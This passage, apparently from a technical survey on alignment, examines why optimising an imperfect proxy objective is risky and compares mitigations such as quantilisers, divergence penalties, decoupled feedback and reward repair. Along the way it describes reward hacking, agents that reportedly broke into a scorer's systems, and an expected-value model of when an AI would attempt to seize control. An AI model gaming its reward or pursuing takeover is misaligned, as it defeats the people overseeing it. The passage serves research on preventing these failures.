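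Most of Barnett's evidence comes from ordinary requests, which resemble the first way of choosing. Vojta Kovarik, commenting on Barnett's post, accepts that current models care about our preferences. He asks whether they would still care under much stronger optimisation pressure, for instance in a long-running agent.

Learned priors weaken the premise that our assumptions leave some error, but only by making the error likely to be smaller. The theorem that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences still holds, but human writing supplies many of the missing assumptions. A proxy built on a language model is unlikely to get the sign of the reward wrong or omit the value people place on their mothers' health. The remaining errors should be rarer and less basic, but a strong optimiser can still search for them, so the premise about finding errors is almost unaffected.

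### Whether there is a true objective to miss

All four premises refer to an error, meaning a difference between a proxy and a true objective. But people may not have a single true objective. Their choices vary with how the options are described, and anyone giving an account of their values has to decide which of their conflicting statements to count. Maier and colleagues accept that a coherent utility function rarely exists even for one person, and conclude that any approach based purely on maximising is bound to fail.

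Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion from population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people. One of his examples, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles that most people find attractive. Suppose we start with 1,000 people who have very good lives, with a welfare of 100 each, and make three changes:

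| Population | Welfare | Why it is at least as good as the one above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 100 each | |
| The same 1,000, plus a million others | 101 each for the first group, 1 each for the others | Everyone already there is better off, and the new lives are worth living |
| 1,001,000 people | 2 each | Equality is worth a loss to a few if enough others gain |
| 1,001,000 people | 3 each | Everyone is better off |

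The last step is a strict improvement, so the final population must be better than the first. But under the remaining principle, some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. If the first population is that excellent one, it is at least as good as the last, contradicting the first result, so no ranking of outcomes can satisfy all four principles. (If a million extra people aren't enough for the equality step, a larger number will be.)

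Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid this, because people who hold all four principles will make comparisons that no single ranking can fit. Eckersley therefore proposes objectives that are uncertain. One kind leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. In a cycle like this one, it must leave at least two comparisons open, because the other three would otherwise settle the fourth. Another kind gives a probability to each possible ranking. Every ranking violates at least one of the $n$ principles in the cycle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least

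$$\frac{1}{n}.$$

With four principles, at least one therefore has a 25 per cent chance or more of being violated.

These theorems show that every complete ranking conflicts with some principle that people find compelling, but not that the conflict is catastrophic. A system that schedules deliveries, for example, may never have to choose between populations of different sizes. Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with objectives that are certain and open-ended will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only when others threaten a wide range of objectives. These conjectures would connect his results to danger, but he gives reasons for them rather than proofs.

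The lack of a single true objective doesn't remove the risk, either. Suppose ten reasonable accounts of what people want disagree about the best railway timetable but all rank a train crash last. A proxy that ranks the crash above a good timetable is still wrong by every account. But if it ranks one good timetable above another and the accounts disagree about which is better, that ranking may not be an error. This slightly weakens the premise that error always remains, since some apparent errors are only choices between defensible answers, but it doesn't affect the premise about terrible outcomes.

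### When an objective stops changing

A specification could also be accurate at first and go out of date. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that no static encoding of values is enough to keep alignment robust as systems become more capable and autonomous. The argument combines three difficulties. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued. And a powerful system changes the world that its values were written for.

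He calls this last difficulty the *extended frame problem*. For example, developers might train an assistant to get a user's consent before it takes any important action. Later the assistant becomes able to build emotional rapport, and users agree to things they would otherwise have refused. It still obtains explicit approval, but that approval no longer shows that the user chose freely, and the original specification doesn't distinguish between approval and free choice. Maier and colleagues describe a related effect, *performativity*, in which a model changes the data its objective depends on. They leave it out of their main argument because the research is still too preliminary.

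Spizzirri calls the combination a trap because the usual remedy for each difficulty fails because of another. A designer can keep several values separate instead of adding them up, but the system must still choose one action, and data about behaviour can't determine how to weigh the values. The designer can collect more data, but people will express it in concepts that the system's activity is making obsolete.

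One reply is to keep updating the objective. Spizzirri thinks this is the right direction, but that current methods only replace one fixed target with a newer one. How much this matters depends on how fast the target goes out of date. If an objective loses one per cent of its accuracy every month, it is 55 per cent accurate after five years without an update, but yearly updates keep it above 88 per cent. Spizzirri accepts that frequent updates can keep the error tolerable, but he worries that advanced systems' ability to exploit it will grow faster than developers can correct it.

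Spizzirri wants an *open specification*, which would let a system revise both its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret that objective through continuing interaction with people. It is hard to say what would count as one. Any updating procedure that runs on a computer is a program, and if that program stays the same, we could describe it as a fixed objective that takes people's changing judgements as an input. He acknowledges that the strongest objection to his argument is that "open specification" may be only a placeholder for a solution. He also admits that people would have to oversee an open system, and that their rules for doing so could become fixed too.

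He says that recent experiments, in which AI agents behaved worse when given tools and autonomy, confirm that the gap is real. They do show that good behaviour in supervised tests may not carry over once agents have more freedom to act. But nobody has built an open system to compare with these agents, so the experiments can't show that a fixed specification caused the worse behaviour.

Unlike the previous objections, this argument strengthens the premise that some error will remain, particularly for autonomous systems that run for years and change people's lives. The effect is small for a tool that does one limited task under supervision, and Spizzirri agrees that fixed specifications are often adequate there. He doesn't claim to have ruled out every possible fixed specification, and he doesn't estimate how bad the results would be.

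### Systems that do not maximise

The third premise assumes that something searches hard for a high score. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but the resulting model need not be trying to earn reward. It may just have learned habits that scored well. Such a model wouldn't look for flaws in its reward model, so it might never encounter the worst of them.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* partly supports this objection. Optimisation error means training has stopped short of the best proxy score, so it reduces the pressure on the proxy. Maier and colleagues point out that only estimation error changes the objective. The early stopping they recommend works by deliberately leaving a larger optimisation error. Failing to satisfy its training objective can therefore make a model less dangerous as well as less predictable.

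But training is itself a search, and it can exploit a flaw even if the model has no interest in reward. Suppose a model, through habit or luck, hits on a flaw once in a million attempts. The chance of this happening at least once is about 10 per cent in 100,000 attempts and over 99.99 per cent in ten million. Once it has happened, training can make the behaviour more common. If the flaw turns up only once in a trillion attempts, the chance of finding it in ten million is about one in 100,000, so training will almost certainly miss it.

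A system that reasons about how people will score it can find ways to score well without relying on chance. METR concluded that the agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did so mainly to learn how a scorer worked, so some current systems behave this way. Developers can also add optimisation pressure from outside by applying best-of-n selection to a model that doesn't maximise anything itself.

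This objection considerably weakens the third premise as a claim about what must happen. Optimisation will find the errors that training, outside selection or the system's own planning can reach, and these may not include the worst ones. The objection is less reassuring about more capable agents, because better planning could reach more errors. Maier and colleagues expect training to produce such agents, though they acknowledge that researchers only partly understand how agency emerges.

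### How fragile value is

The fourth premise gets most of its support from *value fragility*, the claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when an agent optimises hard for them. Two sets of values may agree in ordinary situations because the things they favour tend to occur together. Under hard optimisation, those things can stop occurring together, as in an extremal Goodhart effect, and the agent then pursues one at the expense of the other.

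The standard illustration, an AI that turns everything into paperclips, is a poor test of the claim because a desire for paperclips is very different from human values, not slightly different. A system with a slightly mistaken idea of honesty would probably behave like an honest one most of the time, and nobody has shown how extreme a situation would have to be before the two differed badly. Fragility also depends on whose values are at stake. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering would not object to a universe of paperclips, since nothing in it would suffer.

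Some values are not fragile, because even a small weight on human welfare can benefit people when an agent's other goals have a limit. Suppose two agents each control 100 units of resources. Each values its own project at 1 point per unit spent and human welfare at 0.01 points per unit spent. The first agent's project can absorb any amount, so it spends all 100 units there and people get nothing. The second agent's project is complete after 10 units, so it spends the other 90 on people. The agents' values differ only after the tenth unit spent on the project.

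An agent with a limited goal might keep using resources to make sure it has succeeded. Eckersley attributes this worry to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and thinks designers could probably avoid the problem by adding a small penalty for using resources. In the example, the weight on human welfare has the same effect. Completing the project is worth 10 points, so the second agent will use another unit on checking only if that raises its chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points. The agent still needs a good idea of human welfare, because if it is mistaken about what helps people, it will use the 90 units on the wrong things.

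Value fragility also affects whether an AI would try to take control. Suppose complete control is worth 1 to it, a failed attempt is worth 0, and a future run by people is worth $h$. It gains on average from trying if its chance of success is greater than $h$. If its values are so different from ours that $h = 0.05$, a 6 per cent chance is enough. If $h = 0.95$, it needs a chance above 95 per cent, and people could raise $h$ further by credibly promising to respect some of its interests. But if taking control were practically certain to succeed, even an AI with $h = 0.99$ would gain by it. The attempt then doesn't depend on fragility, though fragility still affects how bad the result would be for people.

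The fourth premise is the weakest. It is plausible for an agent that has unlimited goals, gives no weight to what people want and controls most of the resources. For fixed objectives in general, it is an assumption, and without it the argument implies only that strong optimisation will achieve less than the proxy indicates.

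## How to act on an objective known to be imperfect

Designers who know that their objective contains errors can optimise it less hard, keep the system close to behaviour they already accept, or continue correcting the objective while the system runs. All of these methods give up some value and need some other knowledge to substitute for the true objective.

### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantiliser* as a safer alternative to a system that maximises its objective. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

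A quantiliser needs a *base distribution* $\gamma$, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as how human traders trade. It ranks the actions by proxy score and keeps the top-scoring slice whose total base probability is $q$. It then picks an action from that slice at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates the traders, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

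No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. If $c$ is any cost that is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

Suppose one in 10,000 of the traders' actions would cause a crash, and $q = 0.01$. The quantiliser causes a crash with a probability of at most 1 in 100, even if the actions that cause crashes have the highest proxy scores, in which case a maximiser would certainly cause one. The designers need to know only that the base distribution rarely produces disastrous actions, not which actions those are.

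Best-of-$n$ selection has a similar guarantee. It can return a disastrous answer only if at least one of its $n$ samples is disastrous, and the probability of that is at most $n$ times the probability for a single sample. Picking the best of 100 answers therefore multiplies the original risk by at most 100.

The cost is that the quantiliser passes over the very best actions. Suppose proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution and are correct, except that they ignore the cost of a crash, which is 100 points:

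| $q$ | Average proxy score | Highest chance of a crash | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.03 | 2.3 | 1 in 300 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 100 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 in 10 | −6.6 |

The best choice here is near 0.03, but the designers could find it only if they knew roughly how likely a crash is and how bad it would be.

The guarantee also covers only one choice. An agent that takes a 1 per cent risk a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one crash. Quantilising once, over whole plans of a hundred trades, would not give a useful guarantee either. About 1 per cent of the human traders' plans would include a crash, so with $q = 0.01$ the bound on the agent's chance of a crash would be close to 1.

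### Random choice among states

Everitt and colleagues adapt the idea to their agents with false reward readings. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. If at most $k$ of $n$ states are corrupt, the best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{k/n}$, and the long-run regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{k/n}\right)^2.$$

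Suppose 10 of 10,000 states are corrupt, so the threshold is 0.968. In this case, the theorem assumes that at least 316 states have a true reward above the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most about 3 per cent, and any other choice earns at least 0.968, so the regret is at most about 0.06. In the earlier example with two false readings among ten states, the bound is 0.69, compared with the 0.9 that the Bayesian agent could lose.

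Choosing at random improves the worst case because the states with falsely high readings are exactly the ones that a maximiser prefers. Random choice would achieve nothing if corruption fell on states at random.

The agent also has to randomise over the states where it earns reward, rather than the routes to them. If the hundred best-scoring routes through a house all end in the shower with the faulty sensor, choosing among them at random still leads to that shower. Everitt and colleagues give a more general method for agents that can't stay in one state. It chooses among policies that earn their rewards in different states, but they say it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

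### The right amount of pressure

Marklund and colleagues, who argued that a capable agent with a fixed objective tends towards catastrophe, also prove that a restrained one can do some good. Their restrained agent starts from $P_0$, which chooses evenly among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the objective. It then picks the distribution $P$ over policies that maximises

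$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0),$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. The solution is the Boltzmann optimiser of Cross and colleagues, applied to policies.

The *Goldilocks' Law* theorem applies when designers can communicate only $K$ bits about the true objective. However small $K$ is, some proxy within that limit and some positive $\lambda$ give the agent an expected true reward above the contemporary value $V_0$. The only condition is that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

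When the pressure $\lambda$ is close to zero, the true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true scores under the starting distribution. Any proxy with a positive covariance therefore helps at first, however little information it contains.

A variant of the railway example shows the rise and fall. Suppose there are ten equally likely policies. One leads to the crash, and three lead to each of the other outcomes. The values are the same as before, so the proxy still scores the crash highest.

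| Pressure $\lambda$ | Average human value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.02 |

The largest possible gain from this proxy is about 0.02, while an agent with the right objective could gain 0.30. In the original version, where the crash began with a probability of 25 per cent, the covariance was slightly negative and any pressure did harm. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that some proxy and some pressure work, but it doesn't provide a way to find them or to predict how large the gain will be.

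### When to stop

Marklund and colleagues mention early stopping as one of the usual ways to restrain a system, and cite *Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) among the work on limiting optimisation. To turn early stopping into a rule, we can again treat a reward function as a direction in the space of policies.

Suppose the designers know that the proxy and the true reward point in directions at most $\theta$ apart. Any step that makes an angle of less than $90^\circ - \theta$ with the proxy is less than $90^\circ$ from the true reward, so it raises the true reward. Training can continue safely until the next step would make an angle of $90^\circ - \theta$ or more with the proxy.

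For the cleaning robot whose proxy ignores the kitchen, $\theta$ is about 35°, so the limit is 55°. A step that raises the chances of cleaning the attic and the bedroom equally is at 0° to the proxy. Later, the robot may run short of time and neglect the kitchen. A step that adds 0.1 to the attic and takes 0.2 from the kitchen is at 72° to the proxy, so the rule stops training just before the true score falls.

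The rule can also stop training too soon. Adding 0.1 to the attic while subtracting 0.09 from the kitchen would raise the true score by 0.01, but the rule stops training because the angle is 58°. Some such loss is unavoidable, because the designers know only the size of $\theta$ and must allow for the worst true reward within that angle. If they underestimate $\theta$, the guarantee no longer holds.

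### Staying near an acceptable policy

In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan replace this angle with a correlation that designers can estimate from ordinary behaviour. A proxy is *$r$-correlated* if its rewards and the true rewards have a positive correlation of $r$ across the situations and actions that a base policy $\pi_0$ produces. As mentioned earlier, they call it reward hacking when optimising such a proxy does worse than $\pi_0$.

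To measure how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from the base, they use the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)} - 1\right],$$

where $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ give the share of time that each policy spends taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If we measure both gains over the base policy in standard deviations, they prove that

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

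Suppose a policy gains 0.8 standard deviations of proxy reward with a divergence of 1. With $r = 0.9$, the true gain is at least 0.4. With $r = 0.5$, the bound is slightly negative, so the policy might do worse than the base. Training can maximise this lower bound by subtracting a penalty from the proxy reward. The penalty is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, so a less reliable proxy keeps the policy closer to the base. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework and penalty strength.

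The proof shows why the penalty uses chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. The correlation determines the variance of the proxy's error under the base policy, but not the shape of its tail. If all we know about a quantity is that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, then a change of policy can shift its average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. KL divergence gives no such limit, which is why a KL penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Between the two policies in the earlier example, which occasionally earned enormous rewards, the KL divergence fell almost to zero, but the chi-squared divergence rose from about 100,000 to 100 million. (The Rényi divergence that Zhang and colleagues proposed is the logarithm of $1 + \chi^2$.)

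The penalty applies to the situations a policy gets into as well as the actions it takes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan describe self-driving cars that stop indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. If a human driver stopped there has a 0.9 probability of staying put for another second, a car that always stays put differs from the human by only 0.1 nats each second, judged by actions alone. But the human would wait a minute only about once in 550 times, so comparing the situations they get into reveals the difference.

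### What the correlation leaves to trust

The method assumes that the base policy is acceptable, since it guarantees only an improvement on that policy. It also assumes that the designers know $r$, but a rare disaster can make $r$ look higher than it is.

Suppose the proxy is right about everything except a disaster with a base probability of one in a million, where it misses a loss of 100 standard deviations. The true value of $r$ is then about 0.995. If a policy raises the chance of the disaster to 1 per cent, it loses one standard deviation of true reward on average, and the chi-squared term subtracts almost exactly that amount. So the penalty works if the designers know $r$. But designers who compared the proxy with human judgements in 1,000 ordinary situations would almost certainly see no disasters, so they would conclude that $r = 1$ and set the penalty to zero.

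The quantiliser has the same problem. A test of a few hundred trades would probably not be enough to tell whether its base distribution causes a crash one time in 10,000 or one time in 1,000.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Instead of restraining the optimiser, designers can have it treat their reward function as evidence of what they want. This is the idea of *inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. The designers chose their reward function with certain test environments in mind, so the agent asks which true objectives would have made that choice sensible there. One way to express this is

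$$P(\hat r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta V(\hat r,\, r^*)},$$

where $V(\hat r, r^*)$ is the true value that an agent optimising the proxy $\hat r$ would have earned in the test environments, and $\beta$ measures how carefully the designers chose. The agent combines this with a prior over true objectives.

Suppose the designers tested a cleaning robot in a house with five rooms, and chose a reward of +1 for each clean room when the only alternative was −1. With $\beta = 1$, this choice is about 150 times as likely if they truly value clean rooms at +1 as it is if they value them at −1. But the house had no rugs, so the choice is not evidence about whether a wet mop ruins them. A robot that treats the reward as evidence of what the designers value therefore stays as uncertain about rugs as it was before, whereas one that took the reward literally would conclude that rugs don't matter.

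Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. If it thinks that mopping a rug is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises the average would mop the rug to save a second. It also has to be averse to risk. A robot that always plans for the worst case would leave every rug alone, but it would clean very little in a house full of rugs.

This approach assumes that the stated reward worked well where the designers tested it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that this assumption fails on its own test problems, where optimising the proxy leads to very poor behaviour from the start. The agent's prior must also include something close to the true objective, or the agent will become confident in a wrong one, as in Arbital's example of an agent that has nothing left to learn about its target.

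### Asking during use

Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy as the agent interacts with its environment. The designers could comment on the agent's behavior, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or it could learn what people want from its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues leave to future work the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe.

Designers might need to supply far less information if they can wait until the agent knows which group of outcomes is attainable. In the paper's special case, with a million groups, they needed at least 2.33 million bits to fix the proxy in advance. If they wait, the agent can propose outcomes from the attainable group one at a time and ask whether each is safe. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of having found a safe one after 69 answers.

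Asking the designers to approve plans in advance replaces a huge specification with the assumption that they can judge an outcome from the agent's description of it. An agent that maintains an electricity grid might propose a plan that reduces outages but also loosens safety limits, and the designers would approve it if the description left out the safety limits. Feedback after the event is easier to get right, but it comes too late to prevent permanent damage.

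### Feedback about other states

An agent can't check a false reward reading if it only learns about the reward of the state it is in. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent receive information in one state about the reward of another. For example, if a household robot's reward sensor is faulty in the shower, the robot can ask someone in the kitchen what showering is worth, and the fault won't affect the answer.

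Suppose there are two states, A and B, with possible rewards of 0 and 1, and the agent knows that at most one of them gives false information. If each state provides information only about itself, and the agent observes 0 in A and 1 in B, it cannot tell whether both readings are true, A is really worth 1, or B is really worth 0. Now suppose each state provides information about both, and both indicate that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. The agent can trust these values, because they could be wrong only if both states gave false information.

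If at most $k$ states give false information, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2k$ states, since a majority of those must be correct. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every state's reward can be observed in one of these ways, and the agent can always get from any state to any other, it learns the whole reward function in a finite expected time. If the agent then maximises its expected true reward, its regret per step falls to zero, which is far better than their earlier theorem allows when any corruption is possible.

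The proof uses a random walk for exploration, and its time limit is very large. With ten states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states, the limit is about 21 billion steps. A better exploration method would presumably need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't include one.

The more serious restriction is that errors have to depend on where the agent is. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor. But if people everywhere overrate confident answers, the agent will receive the same error from every state, and a majority vote won't help. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors of human judgement probably need different assumptions. They recommend drawing on several kinds of evidence, such as stories, demonstrations and careful laboratory evaluations, because these are less likely to share a fault.

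### Repairing a reward function

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the designers' proxy and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The method first trains a policy on the proxy. People then compare pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy, and choose which they prefer. Their choices determine the correction to the proxy, and the cycle repeats with the corrected reward.

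Many corrections usually fit the same comparisons, so the method is biased towards leaving the reward unchanged wherever the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Where the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method is biased towards lowering the reward of the worse run rather than raising that of the better one, which suits the common case in which a proxy overrates something. The method relaxes both biases as training goes on, so that it can also correct a proxy that underrates good behaviour.

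The researchers tested it in four simulations with known true rewards:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | What a policy trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when infections are low |
| Insulin for diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that other cars can't join |
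| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Visits a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

Policies trained on the repaired rewards outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. After two rounds of correction, the method did much better than every alternative on three tasks, and on the traffic task it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. It also outperformed training on the original proxy with a penalty of the kind Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed. The reference policies weren't good enough for staying close to them to work well, but they were still useful for comparison.

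A theorem guarantees that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This is because people have by then compared the two, and the repaired reward matches their answers. The theorem assumes that people never make mistakes, that they compare every relevant pair of runs, and that they judge each run by how far its actions fall short of the best available.

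The experiments were small, with three random seeds for each method, and they used preferences simulated from the true reward instead of human preferences. Training policies for longer on the repaired rewards maintained or improved results on the pandemic and traffic tasks, but eventually made them worse on the insulin task. A repaired reward can therefore be good enough for the amount of optimisation used to produce it but fail under more.

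### Discounting doubtful rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, leaves the proxy as it is but gives less weight to rewards that look unreliable. The agent has five separate estimates of each action's value, with an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_m$. Three simulated annotators also score the rewards, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of their scores. The agent chooses the action with the highest

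$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}.$$

If $\lambda = 5$ and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, an action worth 8 on average, with standard deviations of 2 and 4, scores only 0.5, so the agent would prefer an action worth 1 that everyone agrees on.

In a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that gave high but false rewards, the agent visited the traps 274 times in its last 100 episodes, 93.6 per cent less than the standard agent's total of about 4,290. Its observed reward fell from 165.9 to 1.2, as we would expect if most of the reward came from the traps. In another comparison on a same-sized grid, the counts were 10 and 141, so the percentage is more informative than the totals.

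A smaller experiment also measured the true return, which rose from −19.8 for the standard agent to −4.0. The observed return was 9.1, so the gap between observed and true return was 13.1, not the 3.2 that Singha reports. This is still much smaller than the standard agent's gap of 77.6.

The method assumes that the proxy's error is larger where the estimates disagree more. The experiment met this assumption by design, because one of the three annotators gave the traps highly variable scores. When Singha removed the annotators' disagreement from the formula, visits to the trap in the smaller experiment rose from about 0 to 4, compared with 16 for the standard agent, so the agent's own estimates provided part of the protection. But if all the annotators had liked the traps equally, their scores would have given no warning.

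Dividing by the uncertainty also makes a loss score better the more uncertain it is. An action with an average value of −8 and the same standard deviations as before would score −0.5, so the agent would prefer it to a certain loss of 1. Singha's results about the formula assume positive values. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty would avoid this problem, but Singha rejects that approach because it can make learning unstable.

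### Judging actions instead of outcomes

All these methods still reward the agent for its results. Marklund and colleagues contrast such *consequentialist* objectives with *deontological* ones, which score the agent's actions directly. The usual example is training a system to imitate what people do.

Imitation avoids the usual Goodhart effect because an imitator has no score to maximise and can at best match the person it copies. If it has a one in 10,000 chance of departing from that person's behaviour at each step, the chance of at least one departure in 1,000 steps is just under 10 per cent. These departures are mistakes, and unlike a maximiser's choices, they don't systematically exploit what the designers left out of the objective.

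However, an imitator can't do much that people don't already know how to do. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. To judge the system's actions instead, designers would need to be able to recognise a good step.

An objective that scores actions can also be a proxy. Suppose an agent needs approval for each change to the grid's safety limits, and the reviewers approve any change of 1 per cent or less. Seventy successive increases of 1 per cent would double a limit. If training selects for approval, it will also favour actions that look better to the reviewers than they are. Judging actions is therefore safest when the system imitates those actions and the reviewers understand the consequences of each one.

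### Strong optimisation with safety

A quantiliser shows clearly how much optimisation a safe starting point allows. If a disaster has a base probability of $p$ and the designers will accept a risk of $R$, then $q$ must be at least $p/R$ for the bound to ensure this. The KL divergence from the base distribution is $\log(1/q)$, so they can apply at most

$$\log\frac{R}{p}$$

nats of pressure. With $p$ at 1 in 10,000 and $R$ at 1 in 100, this is 4.6 nats. To apply 20 nats at the same risk, they would need a base distribution that causes a disaster less than once in 48 billion attempts, and they couldn't establish that by testing.

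Methods that add information about the true objective don't have this limit. Under Everitt and colleagues' assumptions about decoupled feedback, the agent learns the true reward and can then maximise it fully. This is the only result here that combines full optimisation with a guarantee of almost no regret, and it holds only if enough of the feedback is correct. When people are wrong about what they want, or can't tell a good outcome from a convincing one, none of these methods provides both full optimisation and that guarantee.

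Designers could also build up strong optimisation gradually, by quantilising, having people check and repair the result, and then using it as the base distribution for the next round. Three rounds with $q = 0.01$ select as strongly as choosing the top one in a million in a single step. Without checks, the upper bound on the risk of disaster would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 after one round and to 100% after two. To keep the bound from rising, the checks between rounds would have to remove at least 99% of the disasters that selection might let in.
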